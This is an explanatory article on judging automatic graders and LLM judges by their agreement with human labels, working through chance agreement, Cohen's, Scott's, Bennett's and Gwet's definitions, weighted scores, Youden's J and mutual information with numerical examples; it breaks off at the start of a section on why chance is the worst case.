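# Chance agreement as the reference point for judging an automatic grader

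## Agreement between an automatic grader and people

An automatic grader labels the outputs of another system, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for an answer, "harmful" or "harmless" for a chatbot's reply, or "met" or "unmet" for one line of a scoring rubric. Some graders are ordinary code, such as a script that runs a test suite on a submitted program and records a pass or a fail, or one that compares an answer with a stored string. Others are large language models, and researchers call these graders LLM judges. An LLM judge receives the output, usually with written instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a label.

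*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, compares code, language models and human experts as graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free text, but its verdicts can change from run to run, and the guide says it must be calibrated against human graders to be accurate. The guide treats human experts as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, which is why developers want an automatic grader.

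The usual compromise is to have people label a sample, have the grader label the same items, and count how often the two labels match. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common next step, in which researchers treat the language model as a valid replacement for the experts if agreement passes a chosen threshold, and rely on its ratings alone from then on. But the agreement rate is harder to interpret than it looks, because two raters who pay no attention to the items will still match on some of them.

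### The two-by-two table

Suppose a person and a grader each label the same ten answers "pass" or "fail". Each answer then falls into one of four cells, one for each combination of the two labels.

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: pass** | 5 true positives | 1 false negative | 6 |
| **Human: fail** | 2 false positives | 2 true negatives | 4 |
| **Total** | 7 | 3 | 10 |

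"Pass" is the positive label here by convention, though a safety test would more likely use "harmful". "True" and "false" are also defined by convention relative to the human label, so a false positive is an item that the grader passed and the person failed, even if the grader was right. Human labels can be wrong. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that on the medical benchmark HealthBench, physicians matched each other about as well (scores of 0.569 to 0.730) as they matched the model (0.572 to 0.706).

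Observed agreement, written p_o, is the share of items on which the two labels match. In the table, the labels match on five passes and two fails, or 70 percent of the items. Many papers report this quantity as "accuracy", and *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) equates the two.

A rater's label rate is the share of items to which that rater gives a particular label. The human's pass rate, h, is 0.6, and the grader's, g, is 0.7. Both come from the totals at the edge of the table, so neither depends on whether the two raters passed the same items.

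Sensitivity and specificity look at the human-positive and the human-negative items separately. Sensitivity is the share of human passes that the grader also passed, five of six, or 83 percent. Specificity is the share of human fails that the grader also failed, two of four, or 50 percent. This grader recognises good answers fairly well and does no better than a coin on bad ones, which the 70 percent would not have revealed. Observed agreement is in fact a weighted average of the two:

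p_o = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × specificity

For the ten answers this gives 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.70. The weights depend on the test set, because h is the share of answers that the human passes. On a set where people pass 95 percent of the answers, the same grader's agreement rises to about 82 percent, because its weakness on bad answers has little effect when there are few of them. On a set where people pass only 20 percent, its agreement drops to about 57 percent. These figures assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one set to the next, which may not be true of real graders.

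Observed agreement also does not show the direction of the errors. The grader in the table made two false positives and one false negative, so it tends to be too lenient. If those two counts were swapped, agreement would still be 70 percent, but the grader would tend to be too strict. Rao and Callison-Burch show that every statistic that treats the two kinds of error alike has the same limitation. They recommend printing the whole table, or at least precision and recall. Precision is the share of the grader's positives that the human also labelled positive, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

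### What 90 percent can mean

Suppose an automatic grader and a person each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 90. Because they pass the same number, the ten disagreements must be five false positives and five false negatives. That leaves 45 answers that both pass and 45 that both fail. The grader therefore catches 45 of the 50 answers the person failed, and most people would be content with that.

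If each rater instead passes 95 of the 100 answers, the ten mismatches again split into five false positives and five false negatives. The person failed only five answers, so the five false positives mean that the grader passed all of them. The five answers that the grader failed were all ones that the person passed. The two raters therefore agree on 90 passes and no fails. Sensitivity is about 95 percent, but specificity is zero, so a grader meant to find bad answers would have found none despite 90 percent agreement.

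The two cases differ in chance agreement, which is the agreement expected if both raters kept their rates of passes and fails but labelled items independently of each other. When both pass half the items, chance agreement is about 50 percent, so 90 percent agreement is far above chance. When both pass 95 percent, chance agreement is about 90.5 percent, and the second grader's agreement was slightly below that.

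Rao and Callison-Burch give a less extreme case, probably closer to what evaluators meet in practice. People give the positive label to 10 of 100 items. The grader finds five of those ten and raises no false alarms, so it agrees with people on 95 percent of the items. A constant grader, which labels every item negative, finds none of the ten but still reaches 90 percent agreement, only five points lower.

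Lopsided labels of this sort are common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed label distributions as usual in safety evaluation, where in some settings nearly every response is labeled as not a refusal. Ordinary product tests can also be lopsided by design. In Anthropic's guide, capability tests should start with a low pass rate, while regression tests, which check that an agent still handles what it used to handle, should have a pass rate close to 100 percent. A team that validates its grader on a regression suite will have very few failures to test it on.

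### Where graders are used and how papers report agreement

LLM judges have spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Fewer than 1 percent used LLM judges before 2023, and 46 percent did in 2025, when the share with human evaluation stood at 43 percent. Checking has lagged behind. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared it explicitly with human judgments. (Yang and colleagues made that count with a language model, whose answers matched human annotators' on 88.9 percent of a sample of 90 papers. This is itself a raw agreement figure of the kind at issue.)

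The most familiar use of automatic graders is scoring benchmarks. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, uses an LLM judge to mark answers right or wrong. To check the judge, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 278 answers (92.67 percent). The paper also includes the two-by-two table, which shows how many of the 22 mismatches were wrong answers marked right and how many were right answers marked wrong.

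In safety tests, the label usually concerns what a model was willing to do. *SciIntBench* (2026) measures whether models follow research integrity norms when a prompt pushes them not to. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request, and one of the two judges, GPT-5.5, matched the majority label on 90.8 percent of 997 valid cases. Such an agreement rate applies only to the items it was measured on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that safety judges generally agree very closely with people on fixed test sets, but that these sets leave out the changes that adversarial attacks cause in a model's outputs. In an audit using 6,442 human-verified samples, such changes reduced the judges' performance to near chance.

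A rubric splits one judgment into many criteria, each with its own agreement and label rates. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, compared a judge with settled human grades on 56 pieces of generated work, one criterion at a time. Exact agreement varied substantially and was lower on several criteria that require running the software or looking at what it displays. A single pooled figure could have concealed this weakness.

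*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that report agreement between an LLM judge and human experts. The values range from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Ranking the 13 judges by these values means little without the label rates, which are needed to calculate chance agreement. An agreement of 0.83 is strong if chance agreement is 0.50 but poor if it is 0.80.

Rao and Callison-Burch audited how 24 papers from 2023 to 2025 on LLM judges and similar evaluators report agreement with people. They sorted the papers by the main kind of judgment. Eleven concern graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5; seven concern choices between two outputs; three concern yes/no labels; two concern panels of several judges; and one concerns labels with more than two categories. The choice of statistic tends to follow the kind of judgment. Papers on graded scores report correlations,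 often several. Papers on yes/no labels and pairwise choices usually report accuracy, agreement, win rate, Cohen's kappa (agreement rescaled so that chance agreement is zero) or F1 (an average of precision and recall). Rao and Callison-Burch do not present the audit as a comprehensive survey, so these counts are only a loose guide to the field.

Rao and Callison-Burch's main complaint is that the papers almost never present their handling of ties, refusals, unreadable outputs and "cannot tell" answers as a deliberate choice. Some researchers drop such items and others count them as one of the valid labels, and the choice can change the measured agreement considerably. In a worked example with 100 items and a third verdict, "cannot assess", Rao and Callison-Burch use the same judgments to obtain 71.4 percent agreement by dropping every item on which either rater abstained, 70 percent by counting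 abstentions as negative, and 60 percent by treating them as a separate category.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 report no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover the main ways such evaluations fail, so the share across the field could well be different.

A grader can pass or fail depending on which agreement statistic is used. The project plan behind *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of machine-written humanitarian situation reports, required agreement of at least 0.7 between judge and human but did not name the statistic. All four LLM judges in the study reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

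*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for AI developers' reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, including one for automated graders. For partial credit on that criterion, a report must state whether the developer validated the grader against human experts, against another automated grader or not at all, and give the number and qualifications of any experts involved. Full credit requires a suitable agreement statistic, such as kappa, and a note on whether the comparison covered all the items or a subset. A developer that skipped validation can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why.

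STREAM assesses how a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the test's quality, so a developer that discloses poor agreement satisfies the criterion as fully as one that discloses good agreement. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate with the automatic grader's at about 0.8. The criterion does not require label rates or the two-by-two table, so a developer could meet it in full and still leave readers unable to work out how much agreement chance alone would have produced.

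## Computing the agreement expected by chance

Chance agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose people pass 160 of 200 answers, so h = 0.8, and a grader passes 150, so g = 0.75. If the grader's labels are independent of the human labels, the grader should pass 75 percent of both the answers that people passed and the answers that people failed. It would then pass 120 of the 160 human passes and 30 of the 40 human fails, leaving 10 answers that both raters fail. They would agree on 120 + 10 = 130 answers, or 65 percent.

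In general, when two raters label independently, the share of items that both pass is the product of their pass rates, and the share that both fail is the product of their fail rates. Chance agreement is the sum:

p_e = hg + (1 − h)(1 − g)

The formula also follows from the weighted average of sensitivity and specificity given earlier. A grader that labels independently of people has sensitivity g and specificity 1 − g, and putting these into that average gives p_e.

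The quickest way to compute chance agreement from a table of counts is to multiply each row total by the matching column total, divide by the number of items, and add the results. Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, applies this method to 94 schoolchildren who answered "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The children gave 63 yes and 31 no answers on the questionnaire, and 67 yes and 27 no answers in the interview. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would have matched for 63 × 67 / 94 + 31 × 27 / 94, or about 54 children (57 percent). The actual answers matched for 86 children (91.5 percent).

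A rearranged version of the formula makes it easier to see how chance agreement behaves:

p_e = 0.5 + 2(h − 0.5)(g − 0.5)

If either rater splits the items evenly between two labels, chance agreement is 50 percent whatever the other rater does. It rises above 50 percent when both raters favour the same label and falls below when they favour opposite ones. If people pass 80 percent of the answers and a grader passes 20 percent, chance agreement is 32 percent.

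The calculation does not assume that the grader guesses. If the grader's 200 labels were shuffled at random among the answers many times, the share of matches would average 65 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The calculation treats the label rates in the sample as exact, which is customary in research on rater agreement, as *Mutual information as a measure of intercoder agreement* notes. A different sample of answers would give somewhat different rates.

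### Two graders with the same pass rate

Suppose graders A and B each pass 150 of the 200 answers. Both have a chance agreement of 65 percent, because they have the same label rates and are compared with the same human labels.

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent labels** | 120 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 65% |
| **Grader A** | 123 | 37 | 27 | 13 | 68% |
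| **Grader B** | 143 | 17 | 7 | 33 | 88% |

Grader A's row is almost the same as the row for independent labels. It has three more true positives and three more true negatives among the 200 answers, so its excess agreement is 3 percentage points. Its sensitivity is 77 percent, compared with 75 for independent labels, and its specificity is 32.5 percent, compared with 25. About 15 percent of random shuffles would agree with people at least as often as Grader A does, so 200 answers are not enough to show that it does better than chance.

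Grader B's excess agreement is 23 points. It finds 33 of the 40 answers that people failed, while Grader A finds 13. Someone who saw only the raw figures might think Grader A is just somewhat worse than Grader B, since 68 percent sounds like a fair amount of agreement.

### The constant grader

A grader that passes every answer has g = 1, so the formula for chance agreement reduces to h. Its observed agreement is also h, because it matches people on every answer they passed and none they failed. For a grader that fails every answer, both quantities are 1 − h. A grader that gives every answer the same verdict therefore has observed agreement equal to its chance agreement, and its excess agreement is zero on any test set.

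The always-pass grader agrees with people on 80 percent of the 200 answers, even though it finds none of the bad ones. Grader A's agreement is 12 percentage points lower.

Bland shows the same thing with invented data, comparing three observers with a reference observer who says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases. Only the first does better than chance. That observer also says "yes" to 20 cases, including 10 of the same ones, and agrees with the reference observer on 80 percent of all cases, compared with 68 percent expected by chance. The second always says "no" and agrees on 80 percent, which is the agreement expected by chance. The third says "yes" to 20 cases independently of the reference observer and agrees on 68 percent, which also equals chance agreement.

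Chance agreement is highest for a grader that always gives the more common human label. With h = 0.8, the formula becomes p_e = 0.2 + 0.6g, so chance agreement rises from 20 percent for a grader that passes nothing to 80 percent for one that passes everything. Adjusting a useless grader's pass rate to maximise raw agreement would therefore produce a grader that passes everything.

If the human labels are constant too, agreement is meaningless. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes two graders that mark every submission "pass". Their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100 percent, so their agreement cannot exceed chance.

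### The limits that label rates set

Once both label rates are fixed, agreement cannot take every value from 0 to 100 percent. Write a for the share of items that both raters pass. The share that both fail must then be 1 − h − g + a, so

p_o = 1 − h − g + 2a

The overlap a cannot exceed the smaller of the two pass rates. It also cannot fall below h + g − 1, because two sets that together cover more than all the items have to overlap. (If h + g is less than 1, the overlap can be zero.) Putting these extremes into the equation gives the limits:

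|h + g − 1| ≤ p_o ≤ 1 − |h − g|

For Graders A and B, agreement with the human grades can range from 55 to 95 percent. It is lowest when all 50 of the grader's fails are answers that people passed, so the two raters agree on 110 passes and no fails. It is highest when the grader's 50 fails include all 40 of the human ones, which leaves only 10 disagreements. Agreement cannot reach 100 percent because the two raters pass different numbers of answers.

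Chance agreement is 65 percent, 10 points above the lower limit and 30 below the upper one. It is above the lower limit unless one rater gives every item the same label, which makes chance agreement and both limits equal. A grader can therefore agree with people less often than chance, but the worst case is chance agreement rather than the minimum, because labels that agree less often than chance are negatively correlated with people's labels and so still carry information.

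With lopsided labels, the lower limit can be very high. In the earlier example, where both raters passed 95 of 100 answers and agreed on 90, the limits are 90 and 100 percent, so the grader had the lowest agreement it could have had.

### More than two labels

The argument from independence works for any number of labels. If people give label k to a share h_k of the items and the grader gives it to a share g_k, they both give it by chance to a share h_k × g_k. Chance agreement adds these products over all the labels:

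p_e = Σ h_k g_k

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks. One person uses the three labels 46, 44 and 10 times, and the other uses them 52, 32 and 16 times. Chance agreement is 0.46 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.16, or 39.6 percent. Observed agreement is 88 percent.

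Merging labels makes agreement look better. If requests and checks become one label in these data, observed agreement rises from 88 to 94 percent, because six of the disagreements were between those two labels. Chance agreement also rises, from 39.6 to 49.8 percent. Merging labels can't lower either figure, so a grader tested on "pass" and "fail" has an advantage in raw agreement over one tested on "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect".

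Having more labels does not guarantee low chance agreement. If all k labels are equally common, chance agreement is 1/k, or 33 percent for three labels. But if both raters give one of three labels to 90 percent of the items and each of the other two to 5 percent, chance agreement is 81.5 percent.

### Rival definitions of chance

Jacob Cohen used the formula above in 1960. Two older definitions also treat the raters as independent, but make different assumptions about how often a rater who guesses would use each label. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein (1954) assumed that such a rater uses all labels equally often. Scott (1955) assumed that both raters share one set of rates for the labels. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, instead assumes that raters guess on only some of the items.

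In the table, m is the average of the two pass rates. For Graders A and B it is (0.80 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.775.

| Definition | Chance agreement for two labels | How a guessing rater labels | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohen** | hg + (1 − h)(1 − g) | At that rater's own rates | 0.650 |
| **Scott** | m² + (1 − m)² | At rates shared by both raters | 0.651 |
| **Bennett and colleagues** | 1/2 (1/k for k labels) | Each label equally often | 0.500 |
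| **Gwet** | 2m(1 − m) | Each label equally often, on some items only | 0.349 |

Grader A's 68 percent agreement exceeds chance by 3 percentage points under the first two definitions, 18 under the third and 33 under the fourth. The choice of definition can therefore affect the result more than any property of the grader does.

Cohen's and Scott's definitions usually give nearly the same chance level. For two labels, Scott's value exceeds Cohen's by (h − g)² / 2, which is about a tenth of a percentage point here. The gap only matters when the raters' pass rates are far apart. If people pass 90 percent of the answers and the grader passes 50 percent, Cohen's chance level is 50 percent and Scott's is 58 percent.

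According to Artstein and Poesio, Scott's version estimates how often two arbitrary raters would agree by chance, and Cohen's estimates it for the two raters who produced the data. They reject the argument, made by some researchers, that Scott's version should be used only when the two raters have similar label rates. The choice should depend on which estimate one wants. Scott's version suits a study of whether labelling instructions work for interchangeable annotators. Cohen's suits the validation of a grader, because the question is about that particular grader, which is not interchangeable with the people.

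The constant grader gives another reason to prefer Cohen's definition here. On the 200 answers, a grader that always gives a pass has 80 percent observed agreement and, under Scott's definition, 82 percent chance agreement. It therefore appears to do slightly worse than chance, although it ignores the answers. Cohen's definition is the only one of the four that gives every constant grader an excess of zero.

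At a given observed agreement, a larger difference between raters' label rates can lower the chance level, and a common complaint about Cohen's definition is that it rewards raters for this difference. Suppose people pass 160 of 200 answers and two graders each agree with them on 70 percent. One grader passes 160 answers, so its chance level is 68 percent. The other passes only 100, so its chance level is 50 percent and its excess over chance is ten times as large. The stricter grader deserves the larger excess because 70 percent is the highest agreement possible with those label rates, and reaching it means failing all 40 bad answers (along with 60 good ones). The first grader fails only 10 of the 40. Artstein and Poesio make a similar point in general terms, that observed and chance agreement come from the same labels, so one cannot hold observed agreement fixed and treat a lower chance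 level as an unearned reward.

The uniform definition from Bennett and colleagues is convenient because it needs no label rates, and it fits tests designed to make the labels equally likely. It is a poor guide when some labels are much more common than others. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel whose members judged cases "appropriate" or "inappropriate", with pairs of members agreeing on 60 to 82.5 percent of cases. If members guessed with equal odds, pairs would agree on 50 percent. If each member said "appropriate" 80 percent of the time, pairs would agree on 68 percent by chance, which is higher than the agreement observed for some pairs.

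Scott objected in 1955 that researchers can lower the uniform chance level by adding labels that nobody uses. If a developer adds "cannot assess" to "pass" and "fail" and neither rater ever chooses it, the uniform level drops from 50 to 33 percent. Cohen's and Scott's levels stay the same, because an unused label adds nothing to the sum. Defenders of the uniform definition argue that it is the best model when nothing is known in advance about the label rates. Artstein and Poesio reply that one can still estimate the rates afterwards from the labels.

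Gwet supposes that a rater either knows the right label or guesses between the two labels with equal odds. When at least one rater guesses on an item, the raters agree half the time, and Gwet counts those agreements as chance agreement. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of items on which at least one rater guessed.

Nobody can observe the share of items on which somebody guessed, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread. The variance of a yes/no label is m(1 − m), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when m is one half, as it would be if all the labels were guesses. Dividing the variance by this maximum gives 4m(1 − m) as the estimated share of items with a guess. Half of that, 2m(1 − m), is the estimated chance agreement. For Graders A and B, this method estimates that somebody guessed on about 70 percent of the answers and that about 35 percent are chance agreements.

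With two labels, Gwet's chance agreement is exactly one minus Scott's. As the labels become more lopsided, Scott's rises towards 100 percent and Gwet's falls towards zero. The two are equal only when the labels are balanced, and both are then 50 percent.

Gwet motivates the change with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both raters say yes to 118 people, and each of the other seven gets one yes and one no. Observed agreement is 94.4 percent, but Scott's chance level is 94.6 percent, so the raters seem to agree less often than chance predicts. Gwet finds this absurd for two raters who agree so often. Under the new formula, chance agreement is 5.4 percent.

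Whether it is absurd depends on what the labels are for. The two raters said yes to 123 and 120 people, so they had to agree on at least 94.4 percent of the cases. They never agreed on a no, so either would be useless for finding the other's rare "no" cases. The grader in the earlier 95-of-100 example was useless in the same way.

The approximation is also least believable on a balanced test set. With m at one half, the formula implies that somebody guessed on every item, even if both raters knew every answer. Gwet argues that the approximation works well when a trait is very rare or very common. In those cases it could suit two experts who are sure about nearly every case and guess on a few hard ones. But the model assumes that every label that isn't a guess is correct, and a validation study is supposed to test whether the grader's labels are correct.

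The uniform level of 50 percent and Gwet's 34.9 percent are both below 55 percent, the lowest agreement that Graders A and B could have. Any grader that passes 150 of the 200 answers would exceed both levels, even if every answer it failed was good. Neither level can therefore test whether a grader adds anything to the label rates. From here on, chance agreement means Cohen's version.

### The uniform baseline in use

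Many evaluations of LLM judges nonetheless use a uniform baseline. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an influential example. Human experts and LLM judges compared pairs of chatbot answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The paper gives the agreement between two random judges as 33 percent when ties count as a third label and 50 percent when only votes with a winner count.

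On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66 percent of votes when ties were included and 85 percent when they were excluded. The experts agreed with one another on 63 and 81 percent, respectively. Much of GPT-4's apparent improvement from 66 to 85 percent comes from dropping the ties, which also raises the agreement expected by chance by 17 points.

The 50 percent baseline is reasonable if the order of the two answers is random. People should then prefer the first answer about half the time, and when one rater splits evenly, chance agreement is 50 percent even for a judge with a strong habit of choosing the first answer. Such habits are common. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75 percent of cases. (In the agreement figures they counted a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.)

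The 33 percent baseline would be exactly right if ties and wins for each side were equally common. The published vote counts allow a rough check. GPT-4 and the experts had 1,343 votes to compare, and both named a winner in 859 of them. They agreed on about 886 votes in total and on about 730 of the 859, so both must have declared a tie about 156 times. Only one of them declared a tie on about 328 other votes, which makes the average tie rate about 24 percent. If each had tied at that rate and split its wins evenly, chance agreement would have been 0.24² + 0.38² + 0.38², or about 35 percent. The 33 percent baseline was close to right in this case, but it may not be in others.

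A baseline of 50 percent is less safe within a single pair of models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. If people and a judge each prefer the stronger of two models 90 percent of the time, they will agree on 82 percent of votes even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. Compared with a 50 percent baseline, that agreement would make the judge look very skilled at comparing individual answers when it may not be.

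Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use uniform baselines for a different kind of agreement. They ask a model to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether the result has that property. The baseline is 1/2 for yes/no tests and 1/K for choosing one of K options. On one test, of correct answers with incomplete reasoning, the ten models were consistent 46 percent of the time on average, slightly below the baseline.

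Cohen's formula would not help in such a test. Only one verdict counts as consistent, so every item has the same reference label, and observed agreement equals chance agreement for any model, just as it does for a constant grader. A uniform baseline at least allows a comparison, but it assumes that a model that guesses says yes half the time. If yes is the consistent verdict, a model inclined to say yes to everything could easily beat that baseline.

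### Ordered scores

Many graders give scores, such as 1 to 3 for poor, fair and good. Exact agreement treats a 1 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. To give partial credit for near misses, assign each pair of scores a weight, with 1 for an exact match and less for scores further apart. Observed agreement is then the average weight over the items. Chance agreement is the average weight that independent raters would get:

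p_e = Σ w_jk h_j g_k

The sum runs over every pair of scores (j, k). Here h_j is the share of items that people give score j, g_k is the share that the grader gives score k, and w_jk is the credit for that pair.

Suppose people and a grader score 100 answers as follows, with half credit for scores one point apart and none for scores two points apart.

| | Grader: 1 | Grader: 2 | Grader: 3 | Total |
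|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 1** | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| **Human: 2** | 2 | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The scores match exactly on 68 of the 100 answers and differ by one point on 30. Observed agreement is 68 percent if only exact matches count, and 68 + 15 = 83 percent if one-point differences get half credit.

Exact matches contribute 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.39 to chance agreement. The four combinations one point apart have a total probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.46, and at half credit they add 0.23. Chance agreement is therefore 39 percent without partial credit and 62 percent with it. Partial credit raised observed agreement by 15 points and chance agreement by 23, so the grader's excess over chance fell from 29 points to 21.

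Giving more credit for near matches raises the agreement expected by chance. If a score within one point counts as full agreement, this grader agrees with people on 98 percent of the answers, but independent labels would agree on 85 percent. On a three-point scale, most pairs of scores are within one point of each other.

Partial credit also raises the agreement of a grader that gives every answer the same middle score. A grader that always gives a 2 matches people exactly on 30 percent of the answers and is one point off on the rest, so with half credit for those its agreement is 65 percent. Its chance agreement is also 65 percent, provided that it is calculated with the same weights.

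## What agreement at the chance level says about a grader

Independent labels agree at the chance level by definition. When there are only two possible labels, the converse also holds, so agreement exactly at the chance level means that the grader's verdicts are independent of the human labels. Knowing the grader's verdict on an answer then doesn't help someone guess the human label if they already know how often people pass answers.

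### Excess agreement as a covariance

Each label is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The covariance of two labels is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The labels' product is 1 only when both raters pass the answer, so its average is the overlap a, and the covariance is a − hg.

Observed agreement is 1 − h − g + 2a. Chance agreement has the same form with hg in place of a, because hg is the overlap of independent labels. Subtracting one from the other leaves

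p_o − p_e = 2(a − hg) = 2 Cov(human, grader)

Sensitivity and specificity give a second version. The overlap a equals h × sensitivity, and the grader's pass rate g equals h × sensitivity + (1 − h)(1 − specificity). Substituting both into a − hg gives

p_o − p_e = 2h(1 − h)J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is known as Youden's J, after the statistician William Youden, who proposed it for medical tests in 1950. Grader A from the earlier table has a J of 0.094, and Grader B has a J of 0.719. People passed 80 percent of the answers, so the factor 2h(1 − h) is 0.32. Multiplying each J by this factor gives the 3 and 23 points of excess agreement already calculated.

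Warrens (2011), in *Chance-corrected measures for 2x2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa*, gives a short proof from the four cells of the table. If a and d are the shares of items on which the raters match, and b and c the shares on which they differ, agreement exceeds the chance level by 2(ad − bc). The difference ad − bc also appears in the numerator of J as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) write it in *Balanced Accuracy*, and Rao and Callison-Burch show that it appears in the numerators of kappa and of the ordinary correlation between the labels. These statistics can give different measures of a grader's quality, but they are all zero when agreement is at the chance level.

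Zero excess also implies independence. If the excess is zero, then a = hg. The share that people pass and the grader fails is then h − a = h(1 − g), and the other two cells work out in the same way. Every cell is therefore the product of its row and column shares, which is the definition of independence. The proof is short because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one free cell.

### What a user learns from a verdict

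Most users of a grader see a verdict on a new answer and want to know how likely a person would be to pass it. Among answers that the grader passes, the human pass rate is a/g. Because a equals hg plus half the excess, the two possible verdicts give

after a pass: h + excess / (2g)

after a fail: h − excess / (2(1 − g))

When the excess over chance agreement is zero, both expressions reduce to h, so the grader's verdict doesn't change the chance that a person would pass the answer. With Grader A, that chance moves from 80 percent to 82 after a pass or 74 after a fail. With Grader B, it moves to 95 after a pass or 34 after a fail.

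Doctors make the same calculation when they revise the probability of a disease after a test. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* presents it as an application of Bayes' theorem that uses the test's sensitivity and specificity. For a pass from Grader A, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.769 / (0.8 × 0.769 + 0.2 × 0.675), which is again 82 percent. The version with the excess shows more clearly that the rarer verdict moves the probability further. Grader A passes three times as many answers as it fails, so a fail moves the probability three times as far as a pass does.

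A fail from Grader A still leaves a human pass much more likely than a human fail. Anyone who had to guess the human label would therefore guess "pass" whatever Grader A's verdict was. This is also why Grader A's raw agreement is lower than that of a grader that passes everything. The difference between a grader's agreement and the always-pass grader's is

p_o − h = (1 − g)(1 − 2q)

where q is the chance of a human pass after a fail. It is positive only if q is below one half, so a grader beats the always-pass grader on raw agreement only if the answers it fails are more likely bad than good. Grader A is above chance and does not meet this harder standard, though someone looking for bad answers would still do slightly better to start with the ones it failed.

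### The information in a verdict

Mutual information measures, as a single number, how much we learn about the human label from the grader's verdict. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) builds it from the surprise of an event, which is −log₂ of the event's probability, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. When people pass 80 percent of answers, a human pass has a surprise of 0.32 bits and a human fail 2.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.72 bits. This average, called the entropy, measures how uncertain the human label is before the grader gives a verdict.

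Mutual information is the average amount by which the verdict reduces that uncertainty:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over the four cells of the table. The numerator is the share of items in a cell, and the denominator is the share expected there if the labels were independent. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the labels are independent.

The uncertainty before grading is 0.722 bits. With Grader A, it is 0.68 bits after a pass and 0.83 bits after a fail, or 0.717 on average, so a verdict provides about 0.005 bits. With Grader B, it is 0.27 bits after a pass and 0.92 bits after a fail, or 0.435 on average, so a verdict provides about 0.29 bits. A perfect grader would provide all 0.722 bits.

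A fail from Grader B leaves more uncertainty than there was at the start, because it moves the probability of a human pass from 80 percent to 34, which is closer to an even bet. Such a result is still informative, as an example from Benish shows. A test changes the probabilities of four diseases from 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The uncertainty is 1.75 bits before and after, but the doctor now suspects a different disease, and by Benish's measure the result provided 5/8 of a bit of information. The information provided equals the drop in uncertainty only on average over all the possible results.

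Grader B's excess agreement is about 8 times Grader A's, but its verdicts provide about 55 times as much information. Near the chance level, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the excess. Each of the four cells differs from its independent value by half the excess, two of them upwards and two downwards. When the logarithms are expanded, the terms proportional to the excess cancel, and the largest remaining terms are proportional to its square:

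I ≈ excess² / (8 ln 2 × h(1 − h) × g(1 − g))

For Grader A this gives 0.0054 bits, compared with an exact value of 0.0052. Halving its excess from 3 points to 1.5 would cut the information in a verdict to about a quarter. A grader slightly above chance is therefore closer to useless than its excess agreement suggests. Its true excess may even be zero, given the sampling error in 200 answers.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels mean. In Benish's example, learning that a patient with even odds of survival has died provides one bit, the same as learning the result of a fair coin toss. A grader for harmful replies and a grader for spelling could have equal mutual information scores, and those scores can't show which errors matter.

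### Why chance is the worst case

Suppose Grader C also passes 150 of the 200 answers, but people passed all 50 answers it fails. Its agreement with people is then 55 percent, the lowest possible at that pass rate.

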